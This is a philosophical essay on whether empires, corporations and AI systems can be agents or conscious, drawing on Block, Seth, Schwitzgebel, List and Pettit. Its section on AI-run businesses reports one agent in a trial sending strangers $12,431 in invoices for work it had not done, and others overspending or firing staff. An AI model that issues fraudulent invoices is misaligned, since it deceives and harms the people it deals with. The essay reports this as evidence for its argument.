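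Block does not think the material itself matters. Neurons that used different ions, or perhaps even silicon, might do as well if they worked by a similar mechanism. He puts the probability that the mechanism matters at 50 per cent. He says we can judge whether other beings are conscious only by extrapolating from ourselves, and we don't know whether to extrapolate from our computations or from the mechanisms underneath them.

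It may also be hard to say where computation stops and mechanism begins. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the paper, Block admits that the mechanism behind one computation may itself be computation, but argues that if we keep going down through the levels of mechanism, we eventually reach something that is not. In an empire, we soon reach the clerks, whose brains have the alternation of chemical and electrical signals that interests Block, though the letters they send each other do not.

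### Metabolism and nervous systems

In an earlier paper, *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Godfrey-Smith argues that philosophers have the wrong picture of the material that minds run on. A cell's chemistry happens in water, at a scale of millionths of a millimetre, where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The cell's working parts are too weak to overpower these collisions, but they bias the resulting random movements so that huge numbers of them add up to something useful.

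Godfrey-Smith uses this to answer a famous argument by Leibniz, who imagined enlarging a thinking machine to the size of a mill. A visitor could walk inside and would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that could explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that a cell is nothing like a mill, so our intuitions about mills are a poor guide to brains. But this reply does not apply to things that are like mills. A visitor to East India House would have seen clerks carrying papers from room to room, and could have asked how that could explain a perception in the Company.

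Godfrey-Smith also connects metabolism with the beginnings of thought. Even bacteria sense their surroundings and respond in ways that keep them alive, which he calls "proto-cognitive". He thinks that life would have had great difficulty starting at the scale of familiar machines, where matter does not move and rearrange itself spontaneously. He leaves open whether living things could build artificial systems that maintain themselves in some other way. In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, Rosenberg (2018) objects that Godfrey-Smith fails to explain how life arises from physical processes, how proto-cognition arises from life, or how experience arises from cognition.

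In his 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith put more weight on nervous systems, which combine connections between particular cells with electrical rhythms that spread across much of the brain. He describes an experiment in which researchers showed fruit flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but when the researchers activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the smaller one more interesting, the flies became more likely to attend to it. One of the brain's own rhythms, at about 20 to 30 cycles a second, also synchronized with the smaller object's flicker.

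The experiment links these rhythms to attention. Godfrey-Smith also claims that the combination of rhythms and connections is central to experience, though he acknowledges that this is a conjecture. If he is right, plants and bacteria lack experience even though they are alive, while a nonliving artificial system might have it if its hardware were sufficiently like a brain. Today's computers would not have experience, whatever program they ran, and neither would an empire, because nothing like these rhythms spreads across it.

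Godfrey-Smith also denies that systems made of different materials can be perfect functional duplicates, because small details such as timing will always differ. They can only be more or less similar. He therefore rejects the argument that we could replace neurons with chips one by one and change nothing. Block's nation would not be very similar to a brain, since people take far longer to answer a radio than neurons take to respond, and an empire that waits ten months for the answer to a letter would be even less similar.

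### Seth on life and consciousness

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He takes the name "biological naturalism" from Searle, who used it for the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of what happens in the brain. Seth does not limit intelligence in general to living things, because he defines it as what a system can do. He thinks some forms of intelligence may be distinctively biological, but his view allows for an AGI that has no experiences.

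Seth begins with the theory of perception he favours, in which the brain constantly predicts signals from the senses and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Our experience is the brain's current best guess about what caused those signals. The brain makes similar predictions about the inside of the body, but these serve mainly to keep things such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth suggests that this is why emotions feel good or bad, whereas visual experience is mostly about what is there.

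Individual cells also work to stay alive. Some of the electrical spikes that neurons produce may protect them from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so the same spike can be both a signal and self-maintenance. Seth concludes that we can't separate what the brain does from what it is, as we can separate software from the computer that runs it. He also appeals to the free energy principle, a mathematical theory that describes both metabolism and perception as ways of minimising a single quantity, though he acknowledges that its larger claims are much debated.

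Seth considers it easier to defend the claim that we can understand human consciousness only in light of our nature as living organisms than the stronger claim that consciousness depends on a living substrate. His evidence does support the weaker claim better. It shows that our experiences are tied to keeping our bodies alive, but it leaves open whether a system with no body to keep alive could have experiences of some kind.

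He also argues from energy use. We can run ordinary software on any suitable machine and get the same result, but only because computers continually correct errors that would turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. This correction uses a lot of energy. Brains use very little, so they probably do not work this way, and if they compute at all, their computations may be inseparable from the tissue that performs them. The philosopher Paul Thagard has argued more generally that processing information takes energy, that the energy needed depends on the material, and that minds therefore depend on what they are made of.

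Energy limits which minds are practical, but it is less clear that it limits which are possible. A mind that needed the entire revenue of Bengal to do what a brain does on three meals a day would be very wasteful, but that wouldn't prove it wasn't a mind.

Meditations on Digital Minds, a blog that reviewed Seth's paper, points out that an AI could be conscious even if computation alone is not enough, because several other theories of consciousness allow for it. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* grants that a simulated metabolism is physically different from a real one, but notes that this difference alone does not show that consciousness requires biology.

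### A robot that repairs itself

Schwitzgebel makes a similar complaint about autopoiesis. He writes that theorists who connect it with consciousness tend to describe the connection's appeal without explaining at any length why a system that does not produce itself couldn't be conscious. He names Seth and the philosopher Evan Thompson as the leading defenders of the view. Thompson was more cautious in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), which explicitly sets aside the claim that only organisms are sentient, because assessing it would require a separate study of artificial systems.

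Schwitzgebel also doubts that machines must lack autopoiesis. He imagines a solar-powered robot that looks for sources of energy and detects and replaces its defective parts, either with parts it builds from local materials or with components it orders online. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it has to keep using energy to stay in one piece. Sensors detect cracks in its plastic shell, and small tubes release lacquer to repair them. It might also build copies of itself. Schwitzgebel grants that the robot would not constantly remake itself at the chemical level, as organisms do, but thinks it would meet the minimal criteria for autopoiesis.

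Jaeger could object that engineers gave the robot its goal of self-repair, and that it isn't making itself if it buys its parts. But no organism makes everything it needs. Humans have to get nine amino acids from food because their bodies can't produce enough of them. The robot depends on outside suppliers far more than we do, but this is a difference of degree, and defenders of Jaeger's view would have to say how much self-production is enough.

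Schwitzgebel also argues that consciousness could arise in beings made differently from us. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so complex life has probably evolved elsewhere, and it would be suspicious if only Earth had conscious beings. Conscious aliens would be unlikely to share the fine details of our neurons. He does not claim that silicon would work too, since all conscious species might share some feature that chips lack. One of the aliens he imagines is an insect-like colony with advanced intelligence as a group. If such a colony could be conscious, being made of separate living bodies would not be enough to rule out consciousness in an empire.

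### Is an empire autopoietic?

An empire, at least in a loose sense, feeds itself by collecting taxes and grain, repairs itself by replacing officials who die, and defends itself by guarding its frontiers. Whether this is autopoiesis depends partly on what we count as the empire's parts.

An empire does not produce its own parts if those parts are people. Seth says that a factory is not autopoietic, or self-producing, because it turns raw materials into cars, not into itself. Similarly, the East India Company trained young men as administrators at its own college but did not produce the men themselves.

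The case is better if the parts are offices, rules and records. Offices issue rules, rules create new offices, and both produce records that later officials rely on. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that social systems are autopoietic in roughly this way, because they consist of communications that lead to further communications. For example, a despatch from London led to a reply from Calcutta, which led to another despatch. But someone had to write each of them, and Luhmann's theory places the writers outside the system.

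Jaeger argues that agency requires what biologists call closure, which means that each process that shapes the system depends on another such process and helps to sustain at least one more. The East India Company came close to this once its taxes were paying for the army that won it more land to tax. The Company also had to keep collecting money and paying people to exist, so no one could have stored it and restarted it later, as they could a language model, which does nothing to maintain itself on a disk.

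The Company's boundary was less like a cell's. A cell builds its own membrane, which controls what goes in and out. An empire's forts and customs posts similarly control what crosses its border, but treaties with its neighbours fix part of that border. People can also live inside an empire without belonging to it, as foreign merchants do, or serve it from outside.

An empire may come closer than a corporation to having goals of its own under Jaeger's test. He says that a program always acts on behalf of somebody else, and the same seems true of the Company, which held its charter from the Crown and paid dividends to its shareholders. It is harder to say on whose behalf an empire acts if it has no founder or owner and each generation of rulers takes over the aim of preserving it. The lack of a designer makes an empire look more like one of Jaeger's agents, but it also makes it doubtful whether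 an empire is an artefact.

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists who introduced the idea of autopoiesis in 1972, disagreed about how it applies to human societies. Varela wanted to keep "autopoiesis" for systems that physically produce their own parts and the boundary that contains them, as cells do. He suggested the broader term "autonomy" for other systems that sustain their own organisation. By his definitions, an empire could be autonomous without being autopoietic.

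If autopoiesis requires a system to make its own parts down to the molecules, it excludes both empires and Schwitzgebel's robot. If it requires only that a system's processes keep one another going, it includes the robot and probably some empires. Today's chatbots fail even this looser test because of how people build and run them, not because they run on silicon. Someone who wants to count empires as agents but exclude every possible machine therefore needs a different criterion, and the most obvious difference between an empire and a machine is that an empire has living members.

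## The reply that an empire gets its agency from living people

According to the parity argument, someone who denies that computers can be agents because of what they are made of must deny it of empires too. A defender of the boundary can answer by pointing to an empire's members. On this view, the British Empire had derived agency, meaning that it could have goals and act on them only because its members did. A computer could not derive agency from its chips, because they have no goals.

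This reply is a reconstruction from several writers. Jaeger and the enactivists mainly compare organisms with machines, not with empires. Velasquez denies that corporations have real intentions, which would mean that empires don't have them either. *From Slaves to Synths?* draws the right contrast between corporations and AI systems, but makes it as a point about law.

List, who opposes the boundary, gives the clearest account of the underlying difference, conceding in a footnote that group agents "coalesce out of human agents", while people typically only design AI systems and put them into operation. So people constitute a firm but only cause an AI system. If everyone at a firm changed their mind about what it should do, the firm's aims would change, whereas a chess computer would play on as before if its programmers changed their minds about chess.

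List does not count this against AI systems. He compares their designers to parents, who help shape their children but cannot normally be held responsible for what the children do as adults. He suggests that AI systems could become more autonomous than groups, because they may need little or no human input once they are running. An empire's dependence on people therefore makes it easier to believe that there is real agency in the empire, but harder to believe that the agency is the empire's own.

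Anyone who gives this reply also accepts that an agent need not itself be alive, so they can no longer deny that a computer is an agent just because it isn't alive. They need a different rule, that an agent must either be alive or have living agents among its working parts. The rule says "working" because having a night watchman does not make a data centre an agent. Presumably people's judgement has to contribute to what the whole does, but it is unclear how much is enough. If one employee who approves the purchases of an otherwise automated company is enough, many AI systems under human supervision would also count as agents.

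### Living parts and organisation

The pedestrians on a street are living people, as the directors of the East India Company were, but List denies that the pedestrians form an agent. If they elected a committee, kept minutes and adopted a policy, they might become one, though they would still be the same people. So a group's agency must depend at least partly on how its members are organised.

Organisation may be necessary for group agency without being sufficient. A crowd needs rehearsal and a score to become a choir, but the choir still needs singers. The example of the crowd changes only how the people are organised, so it doesn't show whether the people are needed. To find that out, we have to replace the people with something else while keeping the organisation the same.

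### Replacing the staff of East India House

Suppose that the East India Company had gradually replaced its staff with machines that sent and answered the same letters, and that would have written whatever the staff would have written if events had gone differently. The second condition rules out a device that only plays back the Company's archive, since nobody thinks such a device decides anything.

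Today's models probably could not do this reliably. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. But the thought experiment only requires that such machines be possible.

The Company replaces its clerks first, so machines now copy the letters, file them and write the abstracts. Both sides can agree that the Company is still an agent, since its officers and directors make the decisions. But the boundary's defender must then admit that many of the Company's living parts contributed nothing by being alive. He can't quite compare the clerks to pens, because whoever writes an abstract influences what the chairmen notice. The other side concedes nothing at this stage but also proves very little.

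Suppose machines next replace the officers. They draft the despatches, as Mill did, and govern Bengal, while the directors still read, amend and sign. The defender can say that the directors are using the machines as tools. That is plausible for a draft the directors have argued over for weeks, but much less plausible for a war that a machine in Calcutta starts and that London hears about months later. The defender then has to say either that nobody started the war or that the directors started it without knowing. He could instead say that the Company becomes less of an agent as people do less of the deciding. That position is coherent, but he would need a way to measure how much of it they do.

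Those who reject the boundary will say that nothing important has changed. To explain the same policies, a historian would still need to attribute the same aims to the Company. If that was a good reason to call the original Company an agent, it is a good reason now. But List's supporters would still have to find the Company's beliefs and goals somewhere in the machines and files. This was easier when Mill had the job, because nobody doubted that the people working there had beliefs.

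Finally, machines replace the directors. Shareholders still own the Company and soldiers still carry out its orders, but no person takes part in its decisions. The defender says the Company has stopped acting, although it still does things that look like actions. But a neighbouring ruler would receive the same demands, backed by the same regiments, and would still need to work out what the Company wanted.

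The defender might say that the Company now gets its agency from its shareholders or founders. But founding or owning something does not make a person a working part of it. If ownership were enough, every computer with an owner would pass the test too.

The other side, which says that the Company is still an agent, has to accept that a company can go to war even if nobody who took part in the decision had a life to lose, or perhaps any experiences at all. Many people will find that as hard to believe as the idea that Block's nation could be in pain, even though the claim is only that the Company acts.

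The Company could have stopped being an agent gradually, just as a man can go bald without any particular hair making the difference, so the defender need not say which appointment ended its agency. But he does have to say what the Company lost. If he says it lost the capacity for experience, he makes consciousness a condition of agency. If he says it lost members with goals of their own, he relies on something like Jaeger's claim that only living things have such goals.

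Derived agency alone does not imply that claim, because it requires only that a group's members be agents, whether or not they are alive. If the machines at East India House are agents, the new Company has derived agency just as the old one did. The reply therefore shows that someone who already believes in the boundary can consistently admit empires, but it gives nobody else a reason to believe in it.

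### Neurons, chips and clerks

Philosophers have imagined a similar replacement inside a brain. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a version in which tiny robots take over from a person's neurons one at a time. The robots send each neuron's incoming signals to an external computer, which simulates the neuron's response, and pass the result to other neurons. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout. Their consciousness might vanish suddenly at some threshold, fade gradually or persist to the end.

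According to one version of integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far a system works as a unified whole, the patient's consciousness would fade until almost nothing was left. The paper asks us to imagine that she accepts this theory. Since her behaviour cannot change, she would go on describing her experiences as before, even after the theory implied that she had hardly any.

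Schwitzgebel objects that these descriptions are no evidence that she is still conscious, because the set-up guarantees them whether she is or not. Likewise, the Company's letters are not independent evidence that it is still an agent, because we stipulated that they would stay the same. But conduct is more closely tied to agency than to experience. If a system responds to every situation as an agent would, that is better evidence that it is an agent than that it feels anything.

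Schwitzgebel's other objection is that no chip could match a neuron closely enough. He takes this from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that the brain's work places tight limits on what could perform it. Small differences in signal timing can have large effects. A neuron's membrane contains tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide spreads through the surrounding tissue and enters cells directly, bypassing the connections between them. Supporting cells, called glia, also influence what neurons do.

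A replacement neuron would have to reproduce the changes inside the original as well as its signals. Cao counts these changes as part of a neuron's output, because they alter how it will respond later. Schwitzgebel concludes that probably only another biological neuron would work. Simulating the chemistry in detail would be hard, since simulating even two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds that a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being may not be possible, because in an oxygen-rich atmosphere it would breathe out silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of sand.

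Cao's objection is much weaker when applied to clerks. A neuron affects its neighbours through many electrical and chemical processes, but a clerk in London affected an official in Calcutta almost entirely through writing. A machine that wrote the same words would have had nearly the same effect. Its speed would hardly have mattered, because answers took months to arrive. The Company also constantly replaced staff who retired or died, and designed its procedures to allow this. Cao is agnostic, and sometimes optimistic, about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions. Copying a letter and summarising a file seem to be abilities of this kind.

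Some of what officials do is never written down. They gossip, flatter their superiors, and learn whom to trust. Inside East India House, this may have spread influence outside the official channels, rather as nitric oxide does in the brain. Officials also change with experience. Mill's last despatches drew on decades of earlier ones, and a machine in his place would have needed to learn from them too. An official can also resign on principle or leak a document. A machine that matched all of this would be much harder to build than one that matched a copyist, and one that matched a governor, who had to deal with people face to face, would be harder still.

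But the machines may not need to match the staff exactly. The argument about neurons relies on the patient's behaviour staying the same, so any imperfection in the chips weakens it. The Company, however, would still have been an agent if it had hired different people, received different advice and adopted different policies, so machines that did the work competently but differently would test the boundary just as well.

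Another of Cao's points helps the defender more. Cao says that people confuse an output with the process that produced it when they argue that problem solving cannot depend on its material because an answer is the same whether spoken or shown on a screen. We can treat the two answers as the same only because we know how to interpret both. Similarly, two identical despatches might come from very different processes, only one of which is a decision. A despatch also needs a reader who understands it, and the machines' letters have such readers while the officers in India are still human. If machines replaced those officers too, a defender could say that the letters no longer meant anything to anyone in the Company.

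### Businesses run by AI agents

Several companies have recently put AI agents in charge of small businesses. *Project Vend* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs, describes a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that later expanded to New York and London. In the first phase, a single agent called Claudius, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, ran the shop and lost money. Anthropic gave Claudius tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once. These notes served some of the same purposes for Claudius as the Company's archive did for its officials.

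In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and two colleagues: Clothius, which designed merchandise, and Seymour Cash, a chief executive that set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved, but Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash and Claudius sometimes spent the night messaging each other about "eternal transcendence".

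The business became more profitable, though Anthropic suspects that this happened in spite of Cash, the chief executive. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic compares these procedures to institutional memory, which fits the idea that organisation contributes to what a group agent can do. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures during the same period, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from organisation. Clothius worked out better than Cash, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of roles. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots, so it is doubtful whether they were two colleagues or one system writing to itself under two names.

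People still stocked the shelves, delivered goods and helped the AI agents out of trouble. Claudius also had to check with a person before buying anything. These people count as living agents among the shop's working parts under a lenient version of the defender's test.

At Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, a machine has the top job and people work under it, which reverses the order of replacement at East India House. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna also hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them. Luna later fired a worker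 who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), the firing was delayed because the staff handbook had disappeared from Luna's working memory.

Because of cases like Andon Market, the defender must specify what living people have to do for a group to have derived agency. The shop may have it if any living agent who carries out the group's decisions is enough, but not if people must make the decisions, however many people it employs. The second rule fits the defender's view better, but it would also mean that the soldiers and porters who make up most of an empire's living members contribute nothing to its agency.

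Memory was also a problem at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona arranged the electricity, hired staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thinks Mona forgot its earlier orders once they fell outside the text it could process.

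Other trials have left people out of daily operations. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a trial in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and another had stopped for more than 40 hours straight. The fake invoices are some evidence that an agent can choose a method that nobody gave it, although the experimenters set the goal.

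Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, comes closer to a Company without human staff. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal 2026) describes the design. Three leading models each started five businesses, and each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website. The models could create more agents to help them but could not ask people for help. All fifteen businesses lost money over the 77 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but sold nothing.

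新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) counted twelve sales, eleven of them by Claude's businesses, which lost an average of $203 each. It also reported Andon Labs' explanation that Astra had concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be most profitable. If that is right, Astra seems to have shown more agency than the sales figures suggest, because it had a goal, judged its prospects and held back as a result.

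Models do better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run an imaginary vending-machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. This suggests that models can pursue one aim over a long series of decisions when the surroundings are simple enough.

Trials like these can show whether AI agents keep to a goal, remember what they have done and work together, and whether an organisation survives when its staff are replaced. Anthropic's shop stayed in business while Anthropic moved it from one model to the next, much as a firm outlasts its employees. This is evidence about List's conditions, but profits are not, because human shops often fail and a badly run company can still be an agent.

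Trials like these cannot settle whether living members are necessary. Even if an AI-run firm prospered for decades, defenders and opponents of the boundary could still disagree about whether it was an agent or excellent automation. People chose the overall goal and supplied the money in all these trials, so even Andon Labs' fifteen businesses were not quite like the East India Company after its last director had gone.

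### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form for companies of this kind. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal person like any other corporation, owned by people but run by AI systems. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, currently requires directors to be natural persons, so under its law AI systems could replace the East India Company's other staff but not its directors.

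The proposal is meant to address the difficulty of telling AI agents apart. To improve someone's internet connection, a model can make seventeen copies of itself, use other companies' models and then delete the copies. If this causes harm, it may be unclear who was responsible, or even how many agents took part. Under the proposal, every act of an A-corp would need a secure digital certificate. The A-corp's human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited powers to other AI systems. Anyone harmed could then trace an act to the A-corp and its owner.

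Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to develop stable goals. AI systems need money and computing power for almost anything they do. An A-corp would hold both, so its managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail, and the survivors would tend to pursue coherent aims. This resembles Kuipers's argument that competition shapes corporations, but it is a prediction about companies that do not yet exist.

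The authors think AI systems already make decisions and pursue goals, and say their case for regulating these systems directly does not depend on consciousness. A defender of the boundary can accept the whole legal scheme and still deny that the A-corp is really an agent. Its owners are alive, but they need not take part in its decisions. If nothing without a life has goals of its own, competition would only produce companies that behave as if they had goals.

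If the prediction came true, however, it would also raise a difficulty for the idea of derived agency, which explains a group's agency by that of members who are clearly agents. In an A-corp, it might be unclear how many AI systems there were or where one ended and the next began, while the corporation itself had stable goals, property and a legal name. The corporation would then be easier to identify as an agent than any of its members.

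## Whether an organisation thinks or only its members do

To an individualist, "the Company decided" is shorthand for what certain people did. In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert observes that English speakers readily say England wants to keep the pound, and asks whether England, as a single body, literally wants anything.

If the individualists are right, an empire cannot be an AGI, because it is many thinkers rather than one. This reasoning doesn't depend on what a thinker is made of, so an individualist can exclude the British Empire and still accept that a computer could be an agent, without having to answer the parity argument.

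### Lifting a piano

Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, explains how a sentence about a group can be true without a group agent. Otherwise, two people could not sing a duet without a third singer. "We lifted a piano" can mean that for each of us there was an event of lifting a piano, so there were as many liftings as people. It can also mean that there was one event, the piano's going up, and each of us was an agent of it. The readings differ only in whether "each of us" or "there was an event" comes first, and neither involves an agent besides the people.

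Ludwig says the same about thinking. "We solved the crossword" means that each of us intentionally contributed to one solution. People who divide up a problem do not create a giant intellect, just as four people lifting a piano do not create a giant. If no one in the group knows the whole solution, it is spread among the members, as the design of a house may be spread over separate drawings for each floor.

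Ludwig's main target is a 2010 paper by Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, which relies on what he calls the social parity principle. Under this principle, a group that carries out a process we would call cognitive if it happened in one head is performing that cognitive process. This differs from the parity argument about substrates. Ludwig asks what makes two processes the same. If they only need to turn the same inputs into the same outputs, the principle is false, because the steps in between matter to whether something is thinking. If the steps must match too, we must already know whether they amount to thinking, and picturing them inside a head does not help.

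One of the paper's examples is the network of paths that people wear across a university's lawns. Walkers want a short route, but they also find it easier to follow grass that others have trodden. Under the right conditions, their paths come close to the shortest network connecting all the buildings. Finding that network is a hard mathematical problem, and no walker has to know that it exists. Ludwig denies that the walkers have solved the problem, because solving a problem involves representing it and trying to solve it. Someone who trips over a treasure chest has not solved the problem of how to pay the mortgage. Likewise, if merchants, soldiers and governors pursued their own ends and a worldwide chain of ports resulted, the chain would not be evidence that the British Empire wanted one.

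In other examples, the members do share a task. A team may be able to assemble a radio although each person knows only some of the steps and whom to ask about the others. Ludwig thinks that the members' skills, and the way they prompt one another, fully explain the result. He also imagines three people who spend their lives on the same problem, each starting where the last one stopped. Together they solve it, but they never exist at the same time, so there is never a group to do the thinking. This shows that achieving something no member could do alone is not enough for a group mind. It leaves open whether a group mind also requires something else the East India Company had, such as members who work side by side and correct one another's drafts.

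Ludwig accepts that a system made up of thinkers could in principle be a thinker. Szanto (2013) defends a similar possibility, that a group of people could literally share a single mental unit. But Ludwig doubts that actual groups are thinkers, because he thinks they are organised nothing like a person who could solve the same problems. He is probably right about how they are organised, but List's conditions do not require an agent to be organised like a person.

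### Synchronised individuals

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that science can explain group behaviour without group agents. She relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. Early humans hunted with partners, and each understood the common goal and both roles. Chimpanzees also coordinate when they hunt monkeys, but Tomasello thinks each is trying to catch the monkey for itself. As human groups grew, people came to rely on conventions that everyone knew and expected everyone else to know, so strangers could cooperate without arranging it first. For Spiegel, a state at war is many individuals who have synchronised their intentions in the human way.

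She grants that it is often simpler to talk about groups as agents, but denies that this shows they exist. She compares such talk to thermodynamics, whose laws summarise the behaviour of huge numbers of particles and can be reduced to the more complicated laws of statistical mechanics.

The comparison may help her opponents more. Physicists explained the temperature of a gas by the motion of its particles, but they did not conclude that gases have no temperature. Schwitzgebel (2014) similarly notes in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that many philosophers think conscious experience is reducible to something else, such as brain states, but few infer that it does not exist. So even if we can trace everything a company does to its members, the company may still have goals. Individualists have to show that what we call a company's goals are not goals at all,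 not only that they depend on people.

Spiegel also rejects the argument that companies must have minds because we hold them responsible for what they do. After the firm Cambridge Analytica collected data from about 87 million Facebook users, an American regulator fined Facebook around $5 billion, which seems to treat the company as a wrongdoer. Spiegel replies that such fines always fall on individuals, perhaps on an employee who knew nothing and loses her job. List and Pettit defend the practice because it gives members a reason to keep watch on the people who speak for them. But that reason would hold even if companies had no minds, so the practice is weak evidence that they have them.

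### Three directors vote

List and Pettit's more original argument, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), concerns how a group arrives at its views. Suppose a committee of three East India Company directors must decide whether to annex a neighbouring state. They agree that the Company should do so if and only if the treaties allow it, the new revenue would cover the cost, and the army could hold the territory.

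| | Treaties allow it | Revenue covers cost | Army could hold it | Annex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's opinions are consistent, but the majority's are not. Every premise passes by two votes to one, yet all three directors reject the conclusion that follows. If the committee votes on the premises and draws the conclusion, it is committed to an annexation that every director opposes. If it votes only on the conclusion, it rejects the annexation, but a majority disagrees with each possible reason for rejecting it. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

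In 2002 they proved that other voting rules have the same trouble. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two independent claims and also whether both are true. It shows that no procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent opinions that the members might hold.
- It gives all members equal weight, so it makes no difference who holds which opinion.
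- The group's view on each claim depends only on the members' views on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- The group reaches a view on every claim, and its views are consistent and include whatever follows from them.

The case of three directors shows why, if we also assume that the committee respects unanimous votes, which the theorem does not require. Directors and claims all get equal treatment, so only the number of votes matters. If two votes are enough to accept a claim, the opinions in the table lead to a contradiction. If two votes are not enough, then when two directors accept a claim, the committee must reject it and accept its denial, which has only one supporter. One vote must then be enough for any claim. But suppose each director accepts just one premise, each a different one, and all three reject the annexation. The committee must accept all three premises, since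 each has one vote, but it must also reject the annexation, since the directors reject it unanimously, and this is again a contradiction.

A group therefore has to give up at least one condition. It can let its chairman decide everything, but then its views are just the chairman's. If it requires unanimity instead, the committee in the table would have no view on any of the premises. Majority voting still produces consistent views if the members can stand in a line so that, on every issue, those who say yes are all at one end and those who say no are all at the other. Directors A, B and C cannot be lined up this way.

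The committee's remaining option is to vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, so that its view on annexation no longer depends on what the directors think about annexation. List and Pettit favour procedures like this, and say that a group which uses one develops "a mind of its own". The committee's views still cannot change unless some director's opinions do, a kind of dependence philosophers call supervenience. But the committee's views do not have to match the directors' views issue by issue.

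### Results that nobody believes

The voting case refutes the simplest form of individualism, which holds that "the committee favours annexation" means that most of the directors favour it. It does not show that the committee thinks, because a group's result can differ from every member's opinion without being the opinion of anyone else. For example, if three clerks estimate a harvest at 800, 900 and 1,300 tons, the average is 1,000 tons, which none of them believes.

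Individualists can also offer a better translation, in which each director agreed to act on whatever followed from the premises that passed. Spiegel similarly says that when a procedure fails to combine people's intentions consistently, the members often accept some outcome anyway, whether or not they notice the failure. She objects that List and Pettit bring in a group mind to rescue a group that has, strictly speaking, failed to form a view. Researchers could instead adjust the conditions until they find a workable procedure that most members would accept.

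This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the theorem proves that group minds exist. List and Pettit can argue more modestly that an agent has to keep its beliefs and goals reasonably consistent, which the theorem shows a group cannot always do by polling its members on each issue. Groups that stay consistent need some organisation beyond the poll, and the clerks' average lacks that organisation.

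Strategic voting is a further problem. Director A opposes annexation because he thinks the army could not hold the territory. If he expects to lose that vote, he can pretend to doubt the treaties, so that premise gets only one vote and the annexation fails. To predict the result, we need to know what each director wants and what he expects the others to do, so treating the committee as a single honest reasoner would mislead us. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, questions List and Pettit's realism and asks whether group agency is just a fiction. Strategic voting gives that idea some support, at least for small committees, but it matters less in a large organisation, where a clerk who summarises a letter seldom knows which decision the summary will affect.

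### Pettit's five elements

Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, which we can use to tell group agents from things that only resemble them, such as the clerks' average. The first is purposive flexibility, which means the group can take up different purposes and adapt how it pursues them. The second is individual acquiescence, which means members go along with the group's purposes even if they would have chosen others. Third, the members must authorise a voice by letting some person or body speak for the group and acting on what it says. Fourth, they must construct that voice, because the voting case shows that counting hands on each issue may not produce a coherent one. Fifth, the group needs a capacity for commitment, so that others can rely on its word and complain if it breaks it.

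The East India Company had most of these features, while the clerks' average has none. The Company moved from trade to taxation, the Court of Directors spoke for it, and its officials revised each despatch many times. It also made treaties that outlasted the people who signed them. It was weakest on acquiescence, because its governors in India kept annexing territory against London's wishes.

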